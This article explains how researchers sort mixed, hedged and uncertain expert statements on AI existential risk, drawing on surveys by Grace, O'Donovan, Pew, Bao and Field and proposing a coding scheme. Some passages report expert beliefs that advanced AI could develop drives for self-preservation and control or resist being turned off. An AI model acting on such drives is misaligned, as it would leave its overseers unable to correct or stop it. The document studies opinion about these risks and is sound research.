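# How mixed and hedged expert statements are classified in research on AI risk opinion

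## What is being counted, and why some expert statements are hard to place

Research on AI risk opinion studies what experts in artificial intelligence think about the harm it could do. The gravest harm it covers is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Both sides of the public argument cite the results. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a review of objections to AI risk, quotes Dubhashi and Lappin, who judged the chance of a "singularity" (runaway machine intelligence) to be exceedingly small and added that "most researchers at the forefront" agreed. Other writers say just as confidently that most experts fear a disaster. Any such claim depends on someone sorting experts' statements into categories, and many statements are hard to sort. Some experts expect great good and great harm from the same technology,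 some call disaster possible but unlikely, and others say it depends on what companies do next.

Two well-known results appear to contradict each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) found that the median AI researcher surveyed in the fall of 2023 gave a 5% probability to an existential catastrophe from AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) found that about 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked in the summer of 2024 for the one thing that most worried them about AI.

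The 5% is a probability, while the 3% is a share of people. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5%, and 97 of them worried more about disinformation, unemployment or military use, the group would reproduce both results without any disagreement about the odds. Whether its members are "worried about extinction" depends on what "worried" means, which can't be determined from either number.

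### Where the figures come from

Most figures of this kind come from questionnaires. Researchers ask a sample of people fixed questions, so they know how many people they asked, how many replied and the exact wording each person answered. This lets them compute a percentage with a known denominator. The percentage may still mislead if the people who didn't reply would have answered differently. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 15% of the people contacted took part.

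A tally sorts people by view, using what they have already said in public through interviews, posts and signatures. An early example is Slate Star Codex's 2015 blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which responded to press articles that used the same few skeptics to represent the whole field. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, allowed that a good collection of quotes can show that worry is no longer a fringe view, and pointed out that the total number of names is missing. One name is enough to refute "no serious researcher is worried", but supporting "most researchers are worried" also requires counting the researchers who are not on the list.

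Reviews combine existing studies and tallies, and they keep whatever classifications the earlier work used. In *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), AI Impacts, the research group that also runs the survey by Grace and colleagues, separately listed six surveys of AI experts and two of specialists in AI safety or governance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead puts a survey mean of 14.4% beside the personal estimates of eight named people, which range from 10–20% to 99.9%. All eight are above the 5% median, so a reader who treats them as representative of the field will get too high a figure. The review warns that "doom" means different things to different speakers. This applies to any use of P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

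### From a view to a percentage

In all three kinds of source, a person holds a view and expresses it by giving an answer, making a remark in an interview, or signing a statement. A coder (a person or a program) assigns that response to a category. Someone then counts the responses in each category, and someone writes a headline. This process loses information, and the earliest losses are the hardest to see afterwards.

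A single statement gives only part of an expert's view. A question about what worries someone most doesn't record their other worries, and a quotation gives their view only at the time they said it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a tally by campaigners, includes a researcher whose P(doom) rose from about 20% to over 80% in two years, so the same person could appear on two very different lists depending on when they were quoted.

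Coders can go wrong even when a statement is clear. The website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* places public figures on a scale from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". Its evidence for placing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The editors put Altman under "very unlikely" and marked the entry as their own estimate. Their estimate may be right, but the statement gives no probability, so they must have based the category on something else.

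O'Donovan and colleagues also asked how AI's benefits compare with its risks. Tech Brew (2025) reported the full split: 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. For their headline figure, the researchers combined the first two groups and reported that 87% believe the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. It would be equally correct to combine the last two and report that 42% believe the risks outweigh or balance the benefits. Whether a summary suggests a consensus therefore depends on where it places the middle 33%, whose view is the hardest to sum up in a word.

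Karanam, the survey's main coder, also wrote an article about it, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". The respondents had told the team that something else worried them more. Later in the article, Karanam writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

### The parts of a statement

"Worried" and "skeptical" are labels for a whole person, while most statements make several claims at once. Here is an invented one:

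> If the companies keep racing, there's maybe a 5% chance that we lose control of AI for good this century, and nothing could be worse than that, but disinformation is the more pressing problem and I'm against a pause.

A careful coder would have to pull seven things out of it.

| Element | In the invented sentence | Taken alone, the speaker looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which outcome | Permanent loss of control over AI | Worried |
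| How probable | About 5% | Worried or skeptical, depending on the cutoff |
| By when | This century | Neither |
| On what condition | Companies keep racing | Neither, until someone judges how likely the race is to go on |
| How bad | Nothing could be worse | Worried |
| How high a priority | Below disinformation | Skeptical |
| What policy | No pause | Skeptical |

This speaker's views are coherent. Asked for a probability, the speaker would give the median that Grace and colleagues found. Asked for one top worry, the speaker would say "disinformation" and join the roughly 97% who named something other than existential risk. In a tally of support for a pause, the speaker would count as an opponent.

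The same distinctions matter in real surveys. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved, but acknowledged that respondents might be concerned about a scenario because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. Their data cannot separate these reasons. They also described the alignment problem to respondents, which is roughly the difficulty of getting an advanced AI system to do what people want rather than just what they literally asked for. Of those who answered, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

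The risks experts rate as most severe can also differ from the ones they prioritize. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covered 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th by rated severity but 8th when the experts picked their three top concerns. Some of that gap may arise because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own area but chose their top concerns from the full list.

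The questions behind the 5% result ask about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, admits in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that shortening this to "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had disempowerment in mind.

The same expert can accurately be described as worried or unworried about AI risk, depending on which of their answers is quoted. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. In it, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (very large harms, which need not be existential), and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. These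 shares add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both items, at least 19% must have agreed with both.

### Mixed, hedged, uncertain, or no position

Some statements are hard to classify even after a coder has split them into parts. Coding schemes, the written categories and rules that coders follow, often have a single middle category for these statements, with a name like "neutral" or "unclear", which ends up containing at least four different kinds of statement.

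A mixed statement includes considerations on both sides. Slate Star Codex quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that unconstrained success in AI "brings huge risks and huge benefits". Russell makes two strong claims and hedges neither. This position is common. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Calling these people neutral would be a serious mistake, since they hold strong views in both directions.

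A hedged statement weakens or limits its own claim, through a word like "possibly", a condition, a restricted scope or deference to others. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a collection of quotations, includes a 2018 example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus would not say that the probability of losing control of self-improving AI was zero, but thought the chance of it "happening anytime soon is pretty low". The statement clearly leans towards low concern, but the hedges limit how strongly, and "anytime soon" doesn't cover the longer term.

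Hedged wording is an unreliable sign of uncertainty, because people can hedge out of politeness when they are sure and speak flatly when they are not. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, asked when human-level AI would arrive, used to answer "between five and five hundred years from now", which has no hedging words but expresses great uncertainty. Numerical answers can also obscure uncertainty. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes. These respondents may be unsure which outcome will occur, which is different from expecting a single future with both large benefits and large harms.

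A person takes no position when their statement does not address the claim. O'Donovan and colleagues used one code for responses that did not meaningfully address their question (1.5%) and another for respondents who explicitly had no concern about AI (1.4%). They were right to separate the two, because "nothing worries me" is a view. In practice, though, the two can be hard to distinguish. Their example of a response that fails to address the question is the single word "No.", which another coder might well have read as "nothing worries me".

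Indifference needs careful classification for a similar reason: someone who expects little risk and little benefit from AI has still answered the question. *Whose AI?* (2022), a study of how the public divides on AI, calls people who perceive low levels of both "indifferent" and separates them from people who perceive moderate levels of both.

The statements classed as neutral can matter more to a tally than those classed as worried or unworried. Suppose a tally of 100 statements, each from a different expert, has 40 worried, 20 unworried and 40 neutral. If the neutral ones are all mixed statements that accept that the risk is large, 80 of the 100 experts see a large risk. If none of them takes a position, they drop out, and 40 of the remaining 60 experts are worried, or 67%. If the researcher keeps them in the total without examining them, the figure is 40%.

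### Who counts as an expert

The denominator also depends on whom the researchers include, and their criteria differ considerably. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. O'Donovan and colleagues sampled people with AI-related papers on a preprint server, which brought in scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Field required either a year of work in a machine learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. The 2015 list on Slate Star Codex included only eminent researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity. Because the list selects people by their views, it can show that such researchers exist but can't be used to estimate what percentage of researchers hold those views.

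People also disagree about which kind of expertise counts. *AI Risk Skepticism* records the objection that many leading safety researchers do not write code and so cannot judge the risk. Grace and colleagues say their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Even when the definition is settled, organizers can invite people who do not meet it. AI Impacts reports that the organizers of one forecasting tournament invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert, although Stein-Perlman was not one.

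Field's results suggest how much the choice matters. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, which leans slightly toward agreement. A sample split evenly between safety researchers and academics, with the same group averages, would have averaged 2.42, which leans toward disagreement. Safety researchers were only about 9% of Field's respondents, about ten people at most, so their average is rough, but the 1.7-point gap between them and academics is too wide for the small number alone to explain.

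## Choosing the categories, for statements and for people

A survey or tally can only report views that fit its categories. If researchers provide no category for people who expect both large risks and large benefits from AI, they will count those people under some other view. Researchers usually choose the main categories early, and readers rarely see the alternatives.

Most schemes for sorting opinions about AI follow one of five designs. Stuart Russell's remark that AI "brings huge risks and huge benefits" is a mixed statement. Gary Marcus made a hedged statement in 2018 when he said the chance of losing control of self-improving AI "anytime soon" was low. The five designs classify these statements very differently.

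| Design | Russell's mixed statement | Marcus's hedged statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two camps | Either camp, at the coder's choice | Unworried |
| Two camps and a middle | Middle | Unworried, or the middle if the coder gives weight to the hedge |
| Ordered scale of concern | Anywhere from the middle to the top | Low, but above the bottom |
| Separate scores for risk and benefit | High risk, high benefit | Low risk in the near term, no score for benefit |
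| Several labels per statement | "Large risk" and "large benefit" | "Low probability" and "near term only" |

### What each design does well

Sorting experts into two camps is quick, and it suits questions that have only two answers, such as whether a person signed a particular letter. It works badly for a mixed statement like Russell's, because the coder has to decide which half of the sentence counts. Two careful coders could both understand the sentence correctly and still decide differently. The published total then includes one more "worried" or "unworried" expert, and readers can't tell that a coder had to choose.

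A middle category removes the forced choice, but its meaning depends on what coders put in it. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, a study of articles and posts, used "Neutral" for texts that mentioned both risks and opportunities and "Not applicable" for texts that assessed neither. On the platform WeChat, 37.7% of articles were neutral, 28.1% made no assessment and 27.1% stressed risks. The researchers were right to separate the first two groups, because combining them would have put almost two thirds of the articles in one category. But "Neutral" is a misleading label for texts that describe both good and bad effects.

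Surveys have a similar problem. According to *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, a substantial share of the public chooses the middle when a survey offers an answer like "equally excited and concerned", which reflects "ambivalence or a balanced view". The same answer can therefore come from someone who feels strongly pulled both ways or from someone who has calmly concluded that the good and the bad roughly cancel out.

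An ordered scale runs in steps from one extreme to the other, like the seven-level scale researchers have used to rate climate papers by how strongly they support the view that humans are causing global warming. This is the most natural design for hedged statements, because a weaker claim can get a weaker rating. Marcus's remark belongs low on a scale of concern but above a flat denial of any risk. However, a scale can only show differences along one dimension. Russell's remark expresses both full alarm and full enthusiasm, so a rating halfway between them would misrepresent it.

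Scoring benefits and risks separately avoids the assumption that they are opposites. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, measured perceived benefits and perceived risks with four questions each, because the two "need not be opposite ends of a single scale". The risks included lost jobs, loss of control over people's lives and the manipulation of voters. With two scores, the researchers could test whether people who see benefits support military AI more and, separately, whether people who see risks support it less. A single score of benefits minus risks would have been the same for a respondent who rated both high and one who rated both low. However, separate scores require information about both sides. Survey researchers can ask about both, but people speaking in public often address only one, and a coder who fills in the other is guessing.

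Giving a statement several labels keeps the most detail. O'Donovan and colleagues did this with 3,718 written answers about what most worried AI researchers. One researcher drafted 65 codes from a tenth of the answers, the team reduced them to 51, and each answer could receive up to three codes. The shares in their published table total about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 codes.

Overlapping labels are harder to add up, though. Four of the codes ("malicious use", "misuse", "overuse" and "uncritical use") concern how people use AI. Their shares sum to 26.8%, but the team reports that nearly 25% of answers referred to at least one of them. The sum is higher because it counts answers with two of the codes twice. Merging labels into broader groups therefore requires the coded answers, not just the published totals.

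### A middle answer in practice

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 1,013 AI experts with 5,410 US adults, surveyed in the second half of 2024. Pew recruited its experts from the authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. It asked both groups how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel.

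| | More excited than concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More concerned than excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| US adults | 11% | 38% | 51% |

Pew Research Center's summary of key findings compares the 47% with the 11% and the 51% with the 15%, and leaves out the middle column. The comparisons are accurate and support the headline that experts are much more enthusiastic than the public. But a reader who sees only those four numbers won't learn that "equally" was the experts' second most common answer, after "more excited", or that the same share of the public chose it.

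As in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which side has a majority depends on how the middle is counted. Adding it to the concerned side gives 53% of experts, and adding it to the excited side gives 85%. If a writer drops the middle, the excited side has 47 of the remaining 62 percentage points, and the writer can truthfully say that "three quarters of experts with a clear leaning are excited".

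Reporting all three answers also makes differences among the experts easier to understand. Among the men, 53% were more excited and 11% more concerned, compared with 30% and 24% among the women. By subtraction, up to 36% of the men and 46% of the women answered "equally". Fewer women than men chose "more excited", but much of that difference was made up by "equally" answers rather than "more concerned" ones.

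The share of US adults who give the middle answer has barely changed since then. When Pew Research Center repeated the question in June 2026, 37% gave that answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

Pew's middle answer doesn't show how strongly people feel. "Equally" fits someone with great hopes and great fears as well as someone with hardly any of either. The outer answers have the same limitation. In the 2024 survey, 70% of experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 17% of them were highly concerned about this and still more excited than concerned overall. Coding "more excited than concerned" as "unworried" would misclassify all of those people. The question about overall excitement and concern is also about daily life, so it gives no direct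 evidence of how likely experts think a catastrophe is.

### Scoring risk and benefit separately

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) avoided putting everyone in the middle into a single group. They measured how much risk and how much benefit people saw in AI, then looked for groups with similar patterns. The study covered 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with a survey of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues, who summarize the study, consider it more robust than the better-known surveys of AI researchers.

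| Group | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit | AI scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | Low | High | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | High | Low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

"Skeptical" here means skeptical about AI, and describes people who see high risks and few benefits. In debates about existential catastrophe, a "skeptic" is usually someone who doubts the risk, so merging lists of "skeptics" from the two literatures would combine some of the most worried people with some of the least worried.

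An "ambivalent" scientist expects a lot of good and a lot of harm, while an "ambiguous" one gives middling answers to both sets of questions, perhaps because they expect moderate effects or have no firm view. A single scale from "benefits dominate" to "risks dominate" would place both groups at the center and lose this distinction for 69.7% of the scientists. *Whose AI?*, an earlier study of 2,700 US adults by a team that included the same three researchers, made the same distinction.

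A two-camp scheme has no natural place for the ambivalent or the ambiguous. If "worried" means seeing high risks, the ambivalent count as worried along with the skeptical, which makes 50.4% of scientists and 46.5% of the public worried. If it means seeing more risk than benefit, only the skeptical count, and the figures fall to 9.5% and 25.3%. The same answers can therefore show scientists as slightly more worried than the public or much less worried, depending on the definition. Counting a medium level of perceived risk as worried would also bring in the ambiguous, raising the scientists' figure from 50.4% to 79.2%.

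To find the groups, Bao and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that assumes respondents belong to a small number of hidden groups, or profiles, whose members tend to give similar answers. Researchers choose a number of profiles, and a program searches for the profile sizes and average scores that make the observed answers most probable. They repeat the search with other numbers and normally keep a version that fits well without unnecessary profiles. Labels such as "ambivalent" come from the researchers, who name each profile after looking at its average scores.

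For each respondent, the program also calculates the probability of belonging to each profile:

P(profile *k*, given the answers) = (size of *k* × fit of the answers to *k*) ÷ (sum of size × fit over all profiles)

"Fit" is how probable those answers would be for a member of the profile. Suppose, for illustration, that ambivalent people average 6 out of 7 on both risk and benefit, that ambiguous people average 4 on both, and that scores vary equally within each profile. Someone who scores 5 on both fits the two profiles equally well, so the larger profile is the more probable one. Leaving aside the other profiles, a scientist with these scores has a 40.9 ÷ (40.9 + 28.8), or 59%, probability of being ambivalent. For a member of the public, the probability is 21.2 ÷ (21.2 + 45.9), or 32%. If researchers analyzed the two samples separately and put everyone in their most probable profile, they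 would call the scientist ambivalent and the member of the public ambiguous, even though their answers were identical.

This borderline case is a reason not to treat the percentages as a count of natural types. Latent profile analysis can also divide people into distinct groups when their views vary smoothly. Its main advantage is that researchers don't have to choose in advance a score at which concern begins. But it needs many people's answers to the same questions, so a coder compiling a tally can't use it on a single quotation.

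The study has other limits as an estimate of expert opinion on catastrophe. It covered AI's social impacts, so a scientist could see high risks without expecting an existential catastrophe. About 8% of the scientists contacted took part, roughly the same rate as for O'Donovan's team. Bao and colleagues concluded that research on these attitudes needs finer distinctions and open-ended questions.

### When researchers sort people

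Labeling a person is a stronger claim than labeling a statement, because it implies something about what the person would say at other times and on other questions. Researchers sometimes need to label people anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, did so to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the sources of their disagreement.

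For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics came from the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. All had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters, people with exceptional records on earlier forecasting questions, and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned participants were people the researchers expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. To find them, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then widened the search to other AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

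During the project, the median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours on the project and the skeptics 80, and members of each group could summarize the other side's arguments well. So a lack of contact between the groups probably doesn't explain the gap.

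These numbers are useful for understanding the disagreement between the two groups, but they don't measure how common each view is. The groups were equal in size because the researchers recruited 11 people for each. The mean final forecasts were 23.8% and 0.46%, so the average across all 22 people was about 12%. If the researchers had recruited 2 concerned participants and 20 skeptics with the same group means, the average would have been about 2.6%, even though expert opinion would have been the same.

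The recruitment rules also excluded people with intermediate views. The median researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 5% probability to an outcome similar to the one in this project, which would have been too high for one group and too low for the other. A study of extreme disagreement has good reason to leave such people out, but a reader who assumes the two groups represent the whole field will conclude that hardly anyone holds a view between theirs.

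All the concerned participants were experts, but the researchers had picked them because they were concerned, and two of the skeptics were experts as well. Summarizing the result as "experts say 20%, forecasters say 0.12%" would therefore be another mistake. Participants in the 2022 tournament were not chosen to represent opposing views on AI. There, the median AI expert gave extinction a 3% probability and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, a ratio of about 8 to 1. In the later project, where existential catastrophe also included a collapse from which humanity never recovers, the ratio was about 167 to 1.

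The group labels depend on one outcome and one date. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about other outcomes, the groups gave more similar answers and agreed on one important question.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
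| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 88% | 90% |

The "severe negative effects" were extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

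The two groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and doubted forecasts that rest on many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived.

Many of the skeptics didn't regard themselves as unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another described the overall risk as low at first glance but far too high given the stakes. "Skeptic" accurately describes their forecasts compared with the other group's, but at least some of them do worry about the risk.

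### Clusters of beliefs and clusters of people

Field looked for viewpoints in participants' answers instead of choosing participants for opposite views. Field transcribed 42 interviews with AI experts, used the language model Claude to extract their main objections to worrying about AI safety, and turned the nine most important into survey statements. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. Each then read one of four short texts about AI and rated the statements again, but their ratings changed only slightly.

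Field calculated how strongly answers to different statements went together and describes two clusters. People who treat AI as a "controllable tool" tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. People who treat it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

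The analysis grouped statements and does not report how many people belonged to each cluster, so it doesn't show that experts divide into two camps, although the abstract says that they "cluster into two viewpoints". A link between two statements required a correlation of only 0.25. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, half agree with each of two statements. If the correlation is 0.25, about 62 people accept both or reject both, and the other 38 accept only one. So even when the tendency is real, a large minority may hold views that match neither cluster.

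Field's own results include such people. The statement that technical researchers should be concerned had 78% agreement in the abstract and 77% in the results. The statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, which belongs to the opposite cluster, had 43%. If the same people answered both, at least 20% agreed with both. A person can consistently think that public discussion exaggerates a danger and that engineers should still take it seriously. The first statement is about what researchers *should* do, and agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a particular probability.

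Field also found that respondents who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. One concept tested was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Knowing this concept had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23 squared).

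Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the influence could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The makeup of the sample could also explain part of the link. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program in which Field carried out the study. They knew the concepts and were much more worried than everyone else, so even about ten of them could strengthen a correlation in a group of 111. The 15% figure is also unreliable because it represents only about 4 of the roughly 26 respondents (23%) who knew scalable oversight that well.

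Even the familiarity figures depend on how the categories were merged. According to the abstract, only 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. At least some of that 63% may have heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it. The abstract's figure is therefore too low, because it counts people with slight knowledge as having none.

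The sample is a weak basis for estimating what AI experts in general believe. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 PhD students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Around 10% responded, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey. The results are more useful for showing which beliefs tend to go together than how many experts hold them.

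### A model coding scheme

Coders can avoid many of these difficulties by sorting statements first and labeling people later, if at all. The scheme below applies to one statement at a time. Before using it, the coder writes down, in the speaker's own words, which outcome the statement is about, by what date and under what conditions.

| Element | Question for the coder | Codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
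| Probability | How likely does the speaker say the outcome is? | The number given; low, substantial or high in words; says it is unknown; not addressed |
| Severity | How bad would the outcome be if it happened? | Existential; very large but not existential; smaller; large but unspecified; not addressed |
| Priority | How much attention should it get compared with other problems? | More; about the same; less; high but not ranked; not addressed |
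| Policy | What does the speaker want done? | Supports a named measure; opposes it; supports it on a condition; not addressed |
| Benefit | How much good does the speaker expect from AI? | Large; moderate; small; not addressed |

The first four elements separate views that the word "worried" usually combines. The fifth is for mixed statements, which would otherwise look like plain warnings. The most important rule is that coders never infer the code for one element from the code for another. For example, they can't infer that a speaker thinks extinction is likely because the speaker calls it the worst possible outcome, or unlikely because the speaker opposes a pause in AI development. "Says it is unknown" also has to stay separate from "not addressed", because saying that the probability is unknown is an opinion about it.

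Three real statements show how the scheme works. The first is the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Field quotes as placing that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

| Element | The May 2023 statement | Russell | Marcus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Extinction from AI | Unspecified, from "unconstrained success in AI" | Losing control of self-improving AI "anytime soon" |
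| Probability | Not addressed | Not addressed | Low in words |
| Severity | Existential | Large but unspecified | Not addressed |
| Priority | About the same as pandemics and nuclear war | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Policy | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Benefit | Not addressed | Large | Not addressed |

Most of the cells are correctly marked "not addressed". The website that placed Sam Altman under "very unlikely" based on the May 2023 statement would have had to leave the probability blank. The tally also has a different denominator for each element. If 100 experts have made public statements and only 30 address probability, the tally can show how those 30 divide, but it provides no evidence about the probabilities the other 70 would give.

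For readers who still want to know how many experts are worried, a researcher can publish the number along with the rule used to count them, such as "worried means giving existential catastrophe a probability of at least 10%". Under that rule, every skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project counts as unworried, since none of their forecasts was above 3%. Under the rule "worried means calling the risk too high", the participant who found the risk "far too high considering the stakes" counts as worried instead.

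## Reading a hedge: possibility, condition, scope and deference

Experts often talk about AI risk without giving a numerical probability. They say that AI "could" end in disaster, that the risk is "meaningful", that things will go badly if companies keep racing, or that a colleague's estimate sounds about right. These hedges limit a claim in different ways, and a coder who reads them all as mild concern will misclassify many speakers.

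| Hedge | Typical wording | What the coder records | Mistake to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility word | "could", "might", "plausible" | "Possible", with the probability left blank | Reading it as "unlikely" or as "likely" |
| Verbal probability | "unlikely", "meaningful risk" | The exact words, plus a number only if the speaker gives one | Supplying a percentage |
| Condition | "if we build it" | The condition, and the probability given that condition | Dropping the condition |
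| Limit of time or outcome | "this decade", "loss of control" | The date and outcome in the speaker's words | Stretching the claim to a later date or a worse outcome |
| Attribution | "a colleague puts it at 10%" | The figure, under the name of the person who gave it | Counting it for whoever repeats it |
| Deference | "allowing for what others think" | The personal and the adjusted figure, separately | Publishing one without saying which |

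### Words in place of numbers

A possibility word excludes only the view that something is impossible. *Advanced AI could pose 'catastrophic or existential risks to humanity', Anthropic warns* (Milmo, 2026) reports on the share prospectus of the AI company Anthropic. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree with the claim in that headline, so a coder cannot infer a probability from it. At least one survey has asked researchers to agree or disagree that an outcome is "plausible", a word with the same problem. The headline's quotation marks also open after "could pose", so a coder would have to check the prospectus to find out whether Anthropic or the newspaper chose the hedge.

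People disagree widely about what verbal probabilities mean, even though these look more informative. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes how US intelligence officials discovered this. Sherman Kent sat on the board that reviewed national intelligence estimates. All its members had approved a March 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed something much lower. When Kent then asked the other board members, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

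Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table of five phrases.

| Phrase | Probability | Approximate range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for important outcomes whose odds they could not estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. His scheme lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", at 30%, but a note to readers puts "unlikely" at about one in four. The scheme also has no phrase for anything between 12% and 20%, where several well-known estimates of AI risk fall. According to the CIA's introduction to the essay, Kent's efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

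In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark tested how far people in intelligence and policy offices agreed on what such expressions mean. He sent out a questionnaire and got answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. For each of 41 expressions, they marked, in steps of ten, the chances out of 100 that it conveyed. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

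| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 70 | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
| Could | 50 | 60% | 50 | 56% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 70 | 55% |

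The 50 for "possibly" is misleading because when someone marked a range, Wark recorded its average. A person who thought the word covered everything from 10 to 90 was recorded as 50, the same as a person who took it to mean an even chance.

Coding "unlikely" as 20% would be a bad idea for AI risk, even though the word did reach a consensus. Wark's steps of ten couldn't separate 1% from 5%, and much of the disagreement among experts is at that end of the scale. Suppose nine experts each give 5% and a tenth calls catastrophe "unlikely". If the coder records the tenth answer as 20%, the mean is 6.5%. If the tenth expert meant 1%, the mean should have been 4.6%.

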